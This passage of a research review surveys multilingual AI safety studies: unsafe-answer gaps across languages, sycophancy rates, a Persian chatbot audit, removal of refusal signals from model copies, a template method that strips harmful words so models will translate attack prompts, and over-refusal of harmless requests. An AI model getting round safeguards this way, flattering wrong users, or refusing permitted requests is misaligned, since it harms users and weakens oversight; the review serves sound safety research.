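Including the gaps in the formula improved its predictions of results not used to fit it. Given one safe and one unsafe result, it ranked the safe one higher 94% of the time with the gaps and 89% without them. Large gaps were most common in Javanese and Swahili, and were more common in prompts about physical matters such as theft and weapons than in prompts about discrimination.

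### More failures in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. They included all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude ones. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of the English answers were unsafe, compared with 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Earlier studies had found that models fail most often in low-resource languages, and GPT models often fit this pattern, with their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese.

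These 22 configurations are mostly the same handful of models at different settings. Still, Yoon and colleagues' figures include a similar case, in which the released Qwen2.5 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of the English prompts and 3.2% of the prompts in each of Arabic and Thai.

Zhang and colleagues found that Grok's failure rate was 6 to 9 percentage points higher in English than in any low-resource language, even after they corrected for answers that showed signs of incomprehension. They made the correction because Grok might have seemed safer in Bengali only because it didn't understand the requests. Such signs appeared in 2.2% of its answers.

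Another possibility is that harmful requests written in English lose some of their force in translation. Zhang and colleagues think this is unlikely, because 22 of 53 configurations showed the same pattern on XSafety, a differently constructed prompt set. But XSafety also relies on translation. Eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations showed the pattern on XSafety, so it may depend on the prompts as well as the model. The researchers have no explanation for how it arises inside the models.

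They suggest that developers may have struck different balances between helpfulness and safety. For example, training a model to be especially helpful in English could also make it more willing to answer harmful English requests, and so leave English speakers less protected than others.

### Faults in the test prompts

Native speakers rated 945 translations of MultiJail prompts into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". The average language-specific gap was 0.58 for the worst translations and 0.13 for the good ones. But bad translations were rare, and translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gaps.

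Cultural differences may explain some of the rest. The native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. Some used American slurs or referred to the FBI, and others seemed less threatening in the target language. Because the sample was only 30 prompts from three languages, such mismatches are a plausible explanation for some extreme cases but not a general one.

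GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 original prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using your credit card. Refusing this request counts as safe behavior, even though it denies someone useful advice. This problem affects both studies because Yoon and colleagues used the same prompts to measure safety gain.

Zhang and colleagues' formula is also limited by its assumption that a prompt separates safer from less safe models equally well in every language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested similar formulas on mathematics and general knowledge. It found that a question's difficulty carried over well from one language to another, but its ability to separate strong models from weak ones carried over much less well. If the same is true of safety prompts, some of the apparent gaps may come from the formula.

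The choice of English as the reference language also affects which prompts show the largest gaps. When the researchers repeated the analysis with other reference languages, the lists of the 100 prompts with the largest gaps typically had about 55 in common. That is far more than chance would produce, but low enough to make the list an uncertain guide to which prompts need attention.

Models were less consistent in low-resource languages, sometimes giving a safe answer and sometimes an unsafe one to the same prompt. Testing each prompt only once is therefore less reliable in Javanese than in English.

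### Agreeing with the user

A model can also do harm by agreeing with a user who is wrong, a tendency known as sycophancy. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured it in 38 languages with six downloadable models of 7 to 24 billion parameters. They wrote two fixed replies to each prompt, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, and translated them all. They then calculated which reply each model assigned a higher probability, rather than having it write its own, and averaged over the tokens so that longer replies weren't at a disadvantage.

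The table shows how often the models favoured the reply that agreed. The last column covers five languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are almost absent from the data developers use to train assistants.

| Model | High-resource (19 languages) | Low-resource (14 languages) | Almost absent (5 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
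| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Most of the higher figures are close to 50%, about what a model would score if it understood nothing and favoured each reply equally often. The rise therefore may not be a collapse of alignment, as Shah and colleagues interpret it. Mistral's rise from 28.0% to 57.2% could mean that it flatters Khmer speakers, or that it can't tell agreement from disagreement in Khmer.

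Loss of understanding would also explain why the gap between high-resource languages and the five least-covered ones barely depended on the topic. For Mistral, the gap was 28.8 points on dangerous topics, such as illegal activities, and 29.0 points on neutral ones. A model that can't follow the conversation couldn't distinguish dangerous topics from neutral ones. Shah and colleagues instead take the similar gaps as a sign that safety training gives no extra protection where it matters most.

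On dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, several models favoured the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time, well above chance. This preference might come from the wording, for instance if the agreeing replies repeat more of the user's own words, which would make them easier to predict.

Two volunteers per language checked the translations, and their ratings matched 90% of the time. This match rate doesn't show whether they thought the translations were good.

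Sarvam-M, which specialises in Indian languages, was no more sycophantic in the low-resource group of languages, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, than in the high-resource group. A model therefore need not be more sycophantic in a language that is scarce online if its developers make an effort to cover it. Shah and colleagues credit both the tokenizer and the training data, but developers who adapt one usually adapt the other, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

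### Chatbots in everyday use

People usually use a model through a product that can also search the web and show sources. In March 2026, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested four such products (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok) in English and Persian. It asked them questions about the war with Iran, some of which contained antisemitic ideas. ADL's report, *Lost in Translation*, is unrelated to the study of image judges with the same title.

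All four models were less willing to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian than in English. One question asked whether recent American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", a translation of a common Persian insult. Gemini consistently called the word antisemitic in English, but in Persian it mostly treated the question as one about international relations. When asked in English, Grok firmly rejected the claim that Donald Trump was a puppet of the Jews, but in Persian it sometimes denied only that he was a puppet in the strictest sense.

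ADL suggests that Persian text often uses such terms but seldom explains what is wrong with them, so a model trained on it learns to use the terms without learning why people object to them. ADL did not test this explanation. It judged the answers by what it calls a Western framework, so some people may disagree with its judgments in individual cases.

The differences in quality are less open to dispute. ChatGPT included nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian answers. Some Persian answers described the war as a possibility, although it had begun on 28 February. The war was too recent for the models to have learned about it in training, so the English answers must have drawn on web searches. The products may search less often for questions in Persian. If so, developers could fix this part of the gap without retraining the model.

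ADL's researchers read the audit's Persian answers in machine translation, which can blur how firmly an answer rejects a claim, and a native speaker checked only 20 of them. ADL doesn't report how often each chatbot failed. It also counts 800 answers in total, but eight prompts asked ten times in two languages on four products would give 640. But translation can't explain the missing links, which make it harder for Persian speakers to check an answer.

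Differences between languages can also be more subtle. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, studied 309,815 real conversations that called for a subjective judgement, in the 20 languages people use most with Claude. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the conversations took place over two weeks in May.

Claude labelled the values its own answers expressed, such as encouragement or accuracy. Anthropic then looked for values that tend to appear together and placed each conversation on four scales. The analysis accounted for the subject, the task and the values users expressed.

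| Scale | Languages in which Claude leaned furthest each way |
|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Deference in Arabic, caution in English |
| Warmth or rigour | Warmth in Hindi and Arabic, rigour in English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Depth in English, brevity in Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Candour in Dutch, execution in Indonesian |

Rigour included challenging assumptions and asking for evidence, and warmth included praising a person's ideas. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good the plan is. The Hindi speaker may prefer the gentler reply. But if that reply leaves out a serious flaw in the plan, the two replies differ in quality as well as tone.

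The four scales capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values, so language may affect its behaviour in ways they don't measure. Claude's labels may also be less reliable in some languages, since LLM judges often score the same content differently depending on its language. Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences or how many of them are desirable. It says one possible cause is that training for consistent values works better in languages with more data.

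Anthropic also reports that the evaluations it publishes with new models have found differences between languages in what Claude knows and how it handles sensitive requests. Public institutes have begun to run tests too. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a joint exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom. The institutes tested two downloadable models in ten languages and produced 6,000 newly translated prompts. Such a network can draw on speakers of many languages, whom most university teams have to recruit themselves.

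### Can English-centred training explain the gaps?

Translation errors explain little of the average gap in the studies that checked them. Weak language ability is harder to rule out, because a model that fails to refuse a harmful request in Hausa may not have understood it. One way to check is to test whether the request triggers the same internal signal as it would in English.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, did this for Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers averaged the lists of numbers that represent harmful English prompts inside a model and subtracted the average for safe ones. The result, e, describes how a harmful request shifts the model's internal state in English. They calculated the same shift, t, for each African language and measured how much of the English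 shift it contained:

retained signal = (e · t) / (e · e) × 100%

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. If e is (2, 0) and t is (1, 3), the retained signal is 2/4, or 50%. The 3 makes no difference because the English shift is zero in that direction. A negative result means that harmful requests in the other language shift the model in the opposite direction from harmful requests in English.

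| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10% of the English signal. Llama also refused harmful requests somewhat better in Swahili than in the other three languages. Rewriting the prompts to suit local culture made little difference to the retained signal, so unfamiliar cultural references don't seem to be the main problem.

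The low figures could still reflect poor understanding. The models often repeated themselves or switched language, and sometimes produced corrupted Amharic script. However, Mistral gave a fluent Swahili answer to one harmful request, so poor understanding does not explain its failure to refuse in that case. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational because they observed the signal without changing it.

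Yoon and colleagues removed the refusal signal from copies of Gemma 3, which raised the share of unsafe answers from under 9% to over 82% in all six languages. Gemma's refusals in Korean and Thai therefore depend on the same signal as its refusals in English. The two studies suggest that languages can share a safeguard, but small models may fail to apply it in languages they handle badly. They don't show that the safeguard came from English, because Gemma's developers may have used safety data in many languages.

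Only one of these tests controlled the language of the safety data. Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 general examples, split equally among six languages. One version received another 20,000 general examples in those languages, and the other received 20,000 safety examples in English. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and between 39.5% and 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The researchers left out Korean because the models wrote it too poorly.

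English safety training therefore affected English speakers differently from others, which is direct evidence that the language of the data matters. But it made answers worse mainly for English speakers, the opposite of what happened with Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. In the other four languages, the judge preferred the version with safety training, perhaps because the safety examples contained fuller answers than the general examples they replaced. The researchers compared only the quality of the two versions' answers, so the result doesn't show how well English safety data protected people who used the other languages.

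English-only safety data therefore doesn't fully explain why Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 serve speakers of other languages less well. Their developers may have included other languages but tuned the balance between refusing and helping mainly in English. Outsiders can't check this, because the safety data for these models isn't public.

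## Experiments that add other languages to alignment training

If a model answers harmful requests in Slovak because its safety data is only in English, training it on Slovak refusals should fix the problem. Researchers can test this by changing the training data.

### Refusal training in 12 European languages

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (June 2026), Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani trained Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, using different mixes of languages. They started from copies of the models with the refusal signal removed, like those in Yoon and colleagues' study.

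A language model wrote harmful requests in each of 12 languages. For each request, the researchers paired a refusal, as the preferred answer, with a reply from a model without safeguards. They then trained with DPO on 2,889 pairs per language. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to 1,400 new harmful requests per language. The study's low-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

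| Languages in the training data | Pairs | 8B model, all 12 languages | 70B model, high-resource | 70B model, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English | 2,889 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Training the 70B model on English data alone removed most of the unsafe answers, but it worked less well in some languages. In Slovenian, 19.8% of the answers were still unsafe, compared with 1.5% after training on all 12 languages.

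The full mix had 12 times as many pairs as the English one, so part of its advantage may come from the amount of data. But that probably isn't the whole explanation, because the high-resource mix had six times as many pairs as English alone and only reduced unsafe answers in the low-resource languages from 9.1% to 5.2%. Adding those languages to the training data reduced the figure to 0.8%.

Individual figures are less dependable. In Polish, 8.3% of the 70B model's answers were unsafe after training on every language except English, and 2.1% after training on English alone. There is no obvious reason Polish data would do harm, so the difference may be random variation. Meta had also given both models safety training before the refusal signal was removed. The English pairs may have restored some of the effect of that training, which would make transfer from English look stronger than it is.

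Unlike the 70B model, the 8B model was safer after training on English alone than on all 12 languages, although the paper's text describes the full mix as the safest for both. The 70B results are the better test, because that model almost always answered in the user's language. The 8B model often stopped doing so, and a refusal in the wrong language still counts as safe. After English-only training, 23% of its answers to Slovak requests were in Slovak and 3.6% were unsafe. After training on the full mix, 63% were in Slovak and 9.2% were unsafe.

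Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, using the same number of pairs for each. Training on English led to the fewest unsafe answers, an average of 2.5% across the 12 test languages, followed by French (3.5%) and German (5.8%). Latvian led to the most, at 20.8%. English's lead may come partly from refusals in the wrong language, but it can't come from better human annotators, because language models wrote all the answers.

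The researchers report better transfer between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. Training on Spanish worked well for Portuguese, leaving 1.9% unsafe answers compared with 4.9% after training on Portuguese itself. The evidence for Polish is weaker. Training on Czech left 3.9% unsafe answers in Polish, but training on English, French or German left fewer, and training on Slovak, another close relative, left 12.8%.

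They also write that making the smaller model answer in the user's language can make it less safe. Some of the runs fit this claim. After training on Italian, 79% of the answers to Slovak requests were in Slovak and 25% were unsafe, while after training on French the figures were 8% and 2%. But after training on Lithuanian, only 5% of the answers to Polish requests were in Polish, and 20% were unsafe. The study describes no experiment that required answers in the user's language while keeping everything else the same, so the claim is plausible but was not directly tested.

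Training on safety data in many languages may also make a model worse at everyday tasks. The preferred answer in every pair was a refusal, and the safety tests contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. General knowledge hardly changed, but the 70B model did worse on a small test of everyday tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence, after training on the full mix. An LLM judge's average rating fell from 4.15 to 3.31 out of 5 in the low-resource languages and from 4.53 to 4.32 in the high-resource languages.

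### Templates for 60 languages

Safety-trained models often refuse to translate harmful prompts, which is a problem for developers who want them in Swahili for training or testing. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, October 2026) avoids this by removing the harmful words before translation.

1. A language model replaces the words that make an English request harmful with labelled gaps. "How do I make a fake passport?" might become "How do I make a [forged document]?"
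2. The model translates this template, which no longer looks dangerous, and writes two paraphrases. A second model checks the translation and the position of the gaps.
3. The first model fills the gaps in the target language with general harmful terms. It makes a harmless version too, for example by asking about a birthday card.
4. Where it makes sense, the model also produces a localised version that names a real group, institution or event from a list prepared for that language.
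5. The second model checks that each finished prompt reads naturally and is still harmful, or harmless, as intended.

This turned 2,500 English requests into more than a million prompts in 44 languages, and another 200 into a test in 60 languages. Native or fluent speakers of 11 languages rated a sample at 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some refusals the researchers count as mistakes may have been reasonable.

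The next table gives the percentage of unsafe answers on the 60-language test, and of supposedly harmless requests that each model refused.

| Model | English originals | Translated | Localised | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
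| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |

Olmo appeared perfectly safe when tested only in English, while Llama was at its weakest in English. Localised prompts usually succeeded less often than translated ones, but the two sets differed in wording as well as names. When Neuwinger and colleagues kept the wording fixed in 12 languages, local names made little difference. For Apertus 8B, the share of unsafe answers was 13.1% with local names and 11.2% with general terms. For Olmo, it was 13.3% with local names and 14.0% with general terms.

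The researchers argue that localised prompts are still useful because they reveal different failures. Fewer than half of the requests that succeeded with either local names or general terms succeeded with both. This doesn't prove that the local names were responsible, because any change of words can change the outcome, and two sets of general terms might overlap just as little. In another of the study's tests, trying only one set of words per template missed about half of the templates that could produce an unsafe answer.

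The team then trained small models on the 44-language data. They first fine-tuned the models on refusals and helpful answers written by Gemma 4, then applied DPO to the models' own answers. The table shows percentages before and after this training for four models that were already aligned.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | School mathematics solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
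| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

All four models became safer, and languages left out of the training improved almost as much as those included. So developers can make a model safer in dozens of languages without hiring annotators for each one. But every model got worse at mathematics, which Neuwinger and colleagues attribute to their aggressive fine-tuning. Olmo also refused far more harmless requests. These results come from the whole mix of data, so they don't show how much the local names contributed, or whether an equal amount of English data would have worked as well.

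### Learning from a model's own answers

Refusals are fairly similar in every language, but helpful answers are not, and good examples of them are scarce outside English. One solution is to have the model write the answers itself. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) did this with two models, EuroLLM (9 billion parameters) and a version of Aya (3 billion). They translated 20,000 English prompts into six European languages and had each model write 64 answers to every prompt in each language. They then scored the answers with a reward model that was built on a multilingual model but trained only on English preference data.

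The researchers took the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the answer whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average as the rejected one. If the 64 scores averaged 5 with a standard deviation of 2, for instance, they would reject the answer that scored closest to 1. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

The next table shows how EuroLLM's average score on knowledge and language tests changed, in points, after three kinds of training.

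| Test language | Imitating translated answers | Own answers to English prompts | Own answers to prompts in the test language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | −5.3 | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| German | +0.4 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Spanish | −2.9 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| French | −2.0 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Italian | −7.6 | −0.7 | +3.6 |
| Dutch | −3.9 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Training the model to imitate translated answers usually made it worse, while training it on its own answers did little harm. English prompts did almost as well on these tests as translated ones. Prompts in the test language beat English prompts in four of the six languages, but only Italian gained more than half a point. Even that gain is doubtful, because Italian fell by 1.3 points when the researchers trained on all the languages together.

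Open-ended answers improved more. An LLM judge from the Qwen family preferred the trained EuroLLM to the original in all seven languages, including English, with win rates between 53.8% and 58.4%. Aya's win rates were between 55.5% and 66.3%. A judge from another company, Mistral, found smaller gains for Aya and preferred the original model in Danish and English. The reward model was also built on Qwen, so the Qwen judge may share some of its preferences. No native speakers rated the answers.

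In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a Norwegian model on the same prompts. The first learned to imitate machine-translated answers. The second wrote its own answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that an LLM judge rated highly. Five native Norwegian speakers then compared the models' fluency on 100 new prompts. The second version won 67.5% of the comparisons, with ties (about a third of cases) counted as half a win.

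The judge wrote poor Norwegian, but the version it trained was more fluent than the judge in 91.8% of comparisons. Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with eight judges and, using an automatic measure, found almost no relationship between a judge's fluency and that of the model it trained. A model therefore seems to need less skill in a language to recognise a good answer than to write one.

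The model already wrote fluent Norwegian because researchers had given it extra pretraining on Norwegian text. Enough text for this may be hard to find in a smaller language. The annotators rated only fluency, so the study doesn't show whether Norwegians would agree with the judge about which answers are helpful or appropriate.

These methods need few prompts. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) found that 1,000 prompts raised a Llama model's average win rate across five languages by 7.7 points, and that increasing the number to 5,000 added only another 1.2 points.

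### Native and translated examples at equal size

To find out what native speakers add, researchers have to compare their data with the same amount of translated data. *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) did this for supervised fine-tuning in Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The native examples came from Aya, a project in which volunteers wrote prompts and answers in their own languages. The researchers translated an equal number of Aya's English examples, then trained eight models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, one language at a time.

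Models trained on native data usually scored higher on tests originally written in Russian or Chinese. They also scored higher on a translated test of finding answers in a passage. On translated tests of mathematics and general knowledge, the two kinds of data led to similar scores. A team that relied on those tests would have seen no reason to pay for native data.

Native examples may work better than translated ones because translation introduces mistakes, or because people who write in Chinese ask about different things. To separate these causes, Chen and colleagues translated the native Russian and Chinese examples into another language and back, which adds translation mistakes but keeps the content. Models trained on these back-translated examples did better than those trained on translated English examples, which suggests that missing local knowledge did more harm than clumsy wording.

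Individual translation mistakes can still be serious. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found that machine translations of instructions into Basque were generally good, but one request to translate a sentence into English had become a request to translate it into Basque.

This is only indirect evidence about annotators. The volunteers wrote the examples, so the benefit could come from their choice of subject rather than better judgement. A direct test would take one set of prompts and answers translated from English into, say, Russian, and train one reward model on native speakers' choices and another on the labels from the English originals. If the first model was better at predicting what other Russian speakers prefer, native speakers' judgement would have value apart from their choice of subject.

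### Transfer or native data

Supporters of transfer can point to large safety gains without new human labels, and to fluent Norwegian without Norwegian example answers. Better training methods may also make translated data more useful. *MPO* tested its safety training method on translations from three programs of different quality. The method gave the best results with all three, while the results of other methods varied considerably. Transfer mainly requires computing power and enough pretraining for the model to write the language well.

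Supporters of native data argue that translation can only cover harms that someone has already thought of in English. A translated prompt about American voter fraud won't teach a model how people cheat in Indonesian elections. Adding local names to a template doesn't fully solve this, because the underlying request still comes from an English dataset. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) instead defines 25 kinds of harm for each country it covers, based on local institutions, online platforms and laws.

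The case for native data is weaker for ordinary refusals than for questions of value. Using local names in requests barely changed how often they succeeded, and models wrote the data that made Llama safer in Slovenian. Most of the evidence for transfer can't show whether alignment on questions of value carries over to other languages. If a reward model and an LLM judge both learned mainly from English preferences, the judge may give a high score to an answer that a Danish speaker would find rude.

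Human preference data is expensive, and even large projects collect little of it in some languages. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, but only about 170 of its 8,063 multilingual pairs (2.1%) were in Indonesian. In the Norwegian study, each annotator took 15 to 20 hours to compare 300 pairs, or three to four minutes per pair. At that rate, having three people judge 2,889 pairs, the number per language in the refusal study, would take roughly 430 to 580 hours. A large company could easily afford this for Slovenian. For 60 languages it would take at least 26,000 hours, and finding suitable annotators would often be harder than paying them.

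Some developers combine translated and native data. The preference data for *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish models, includes translated, adapted and original Polish material, with some prompts on controversial topics. When the budget is small, native speakers' time is probably best spent on local subjects and on testing the finished model, since translated tests can miss the improvements that native data brings.
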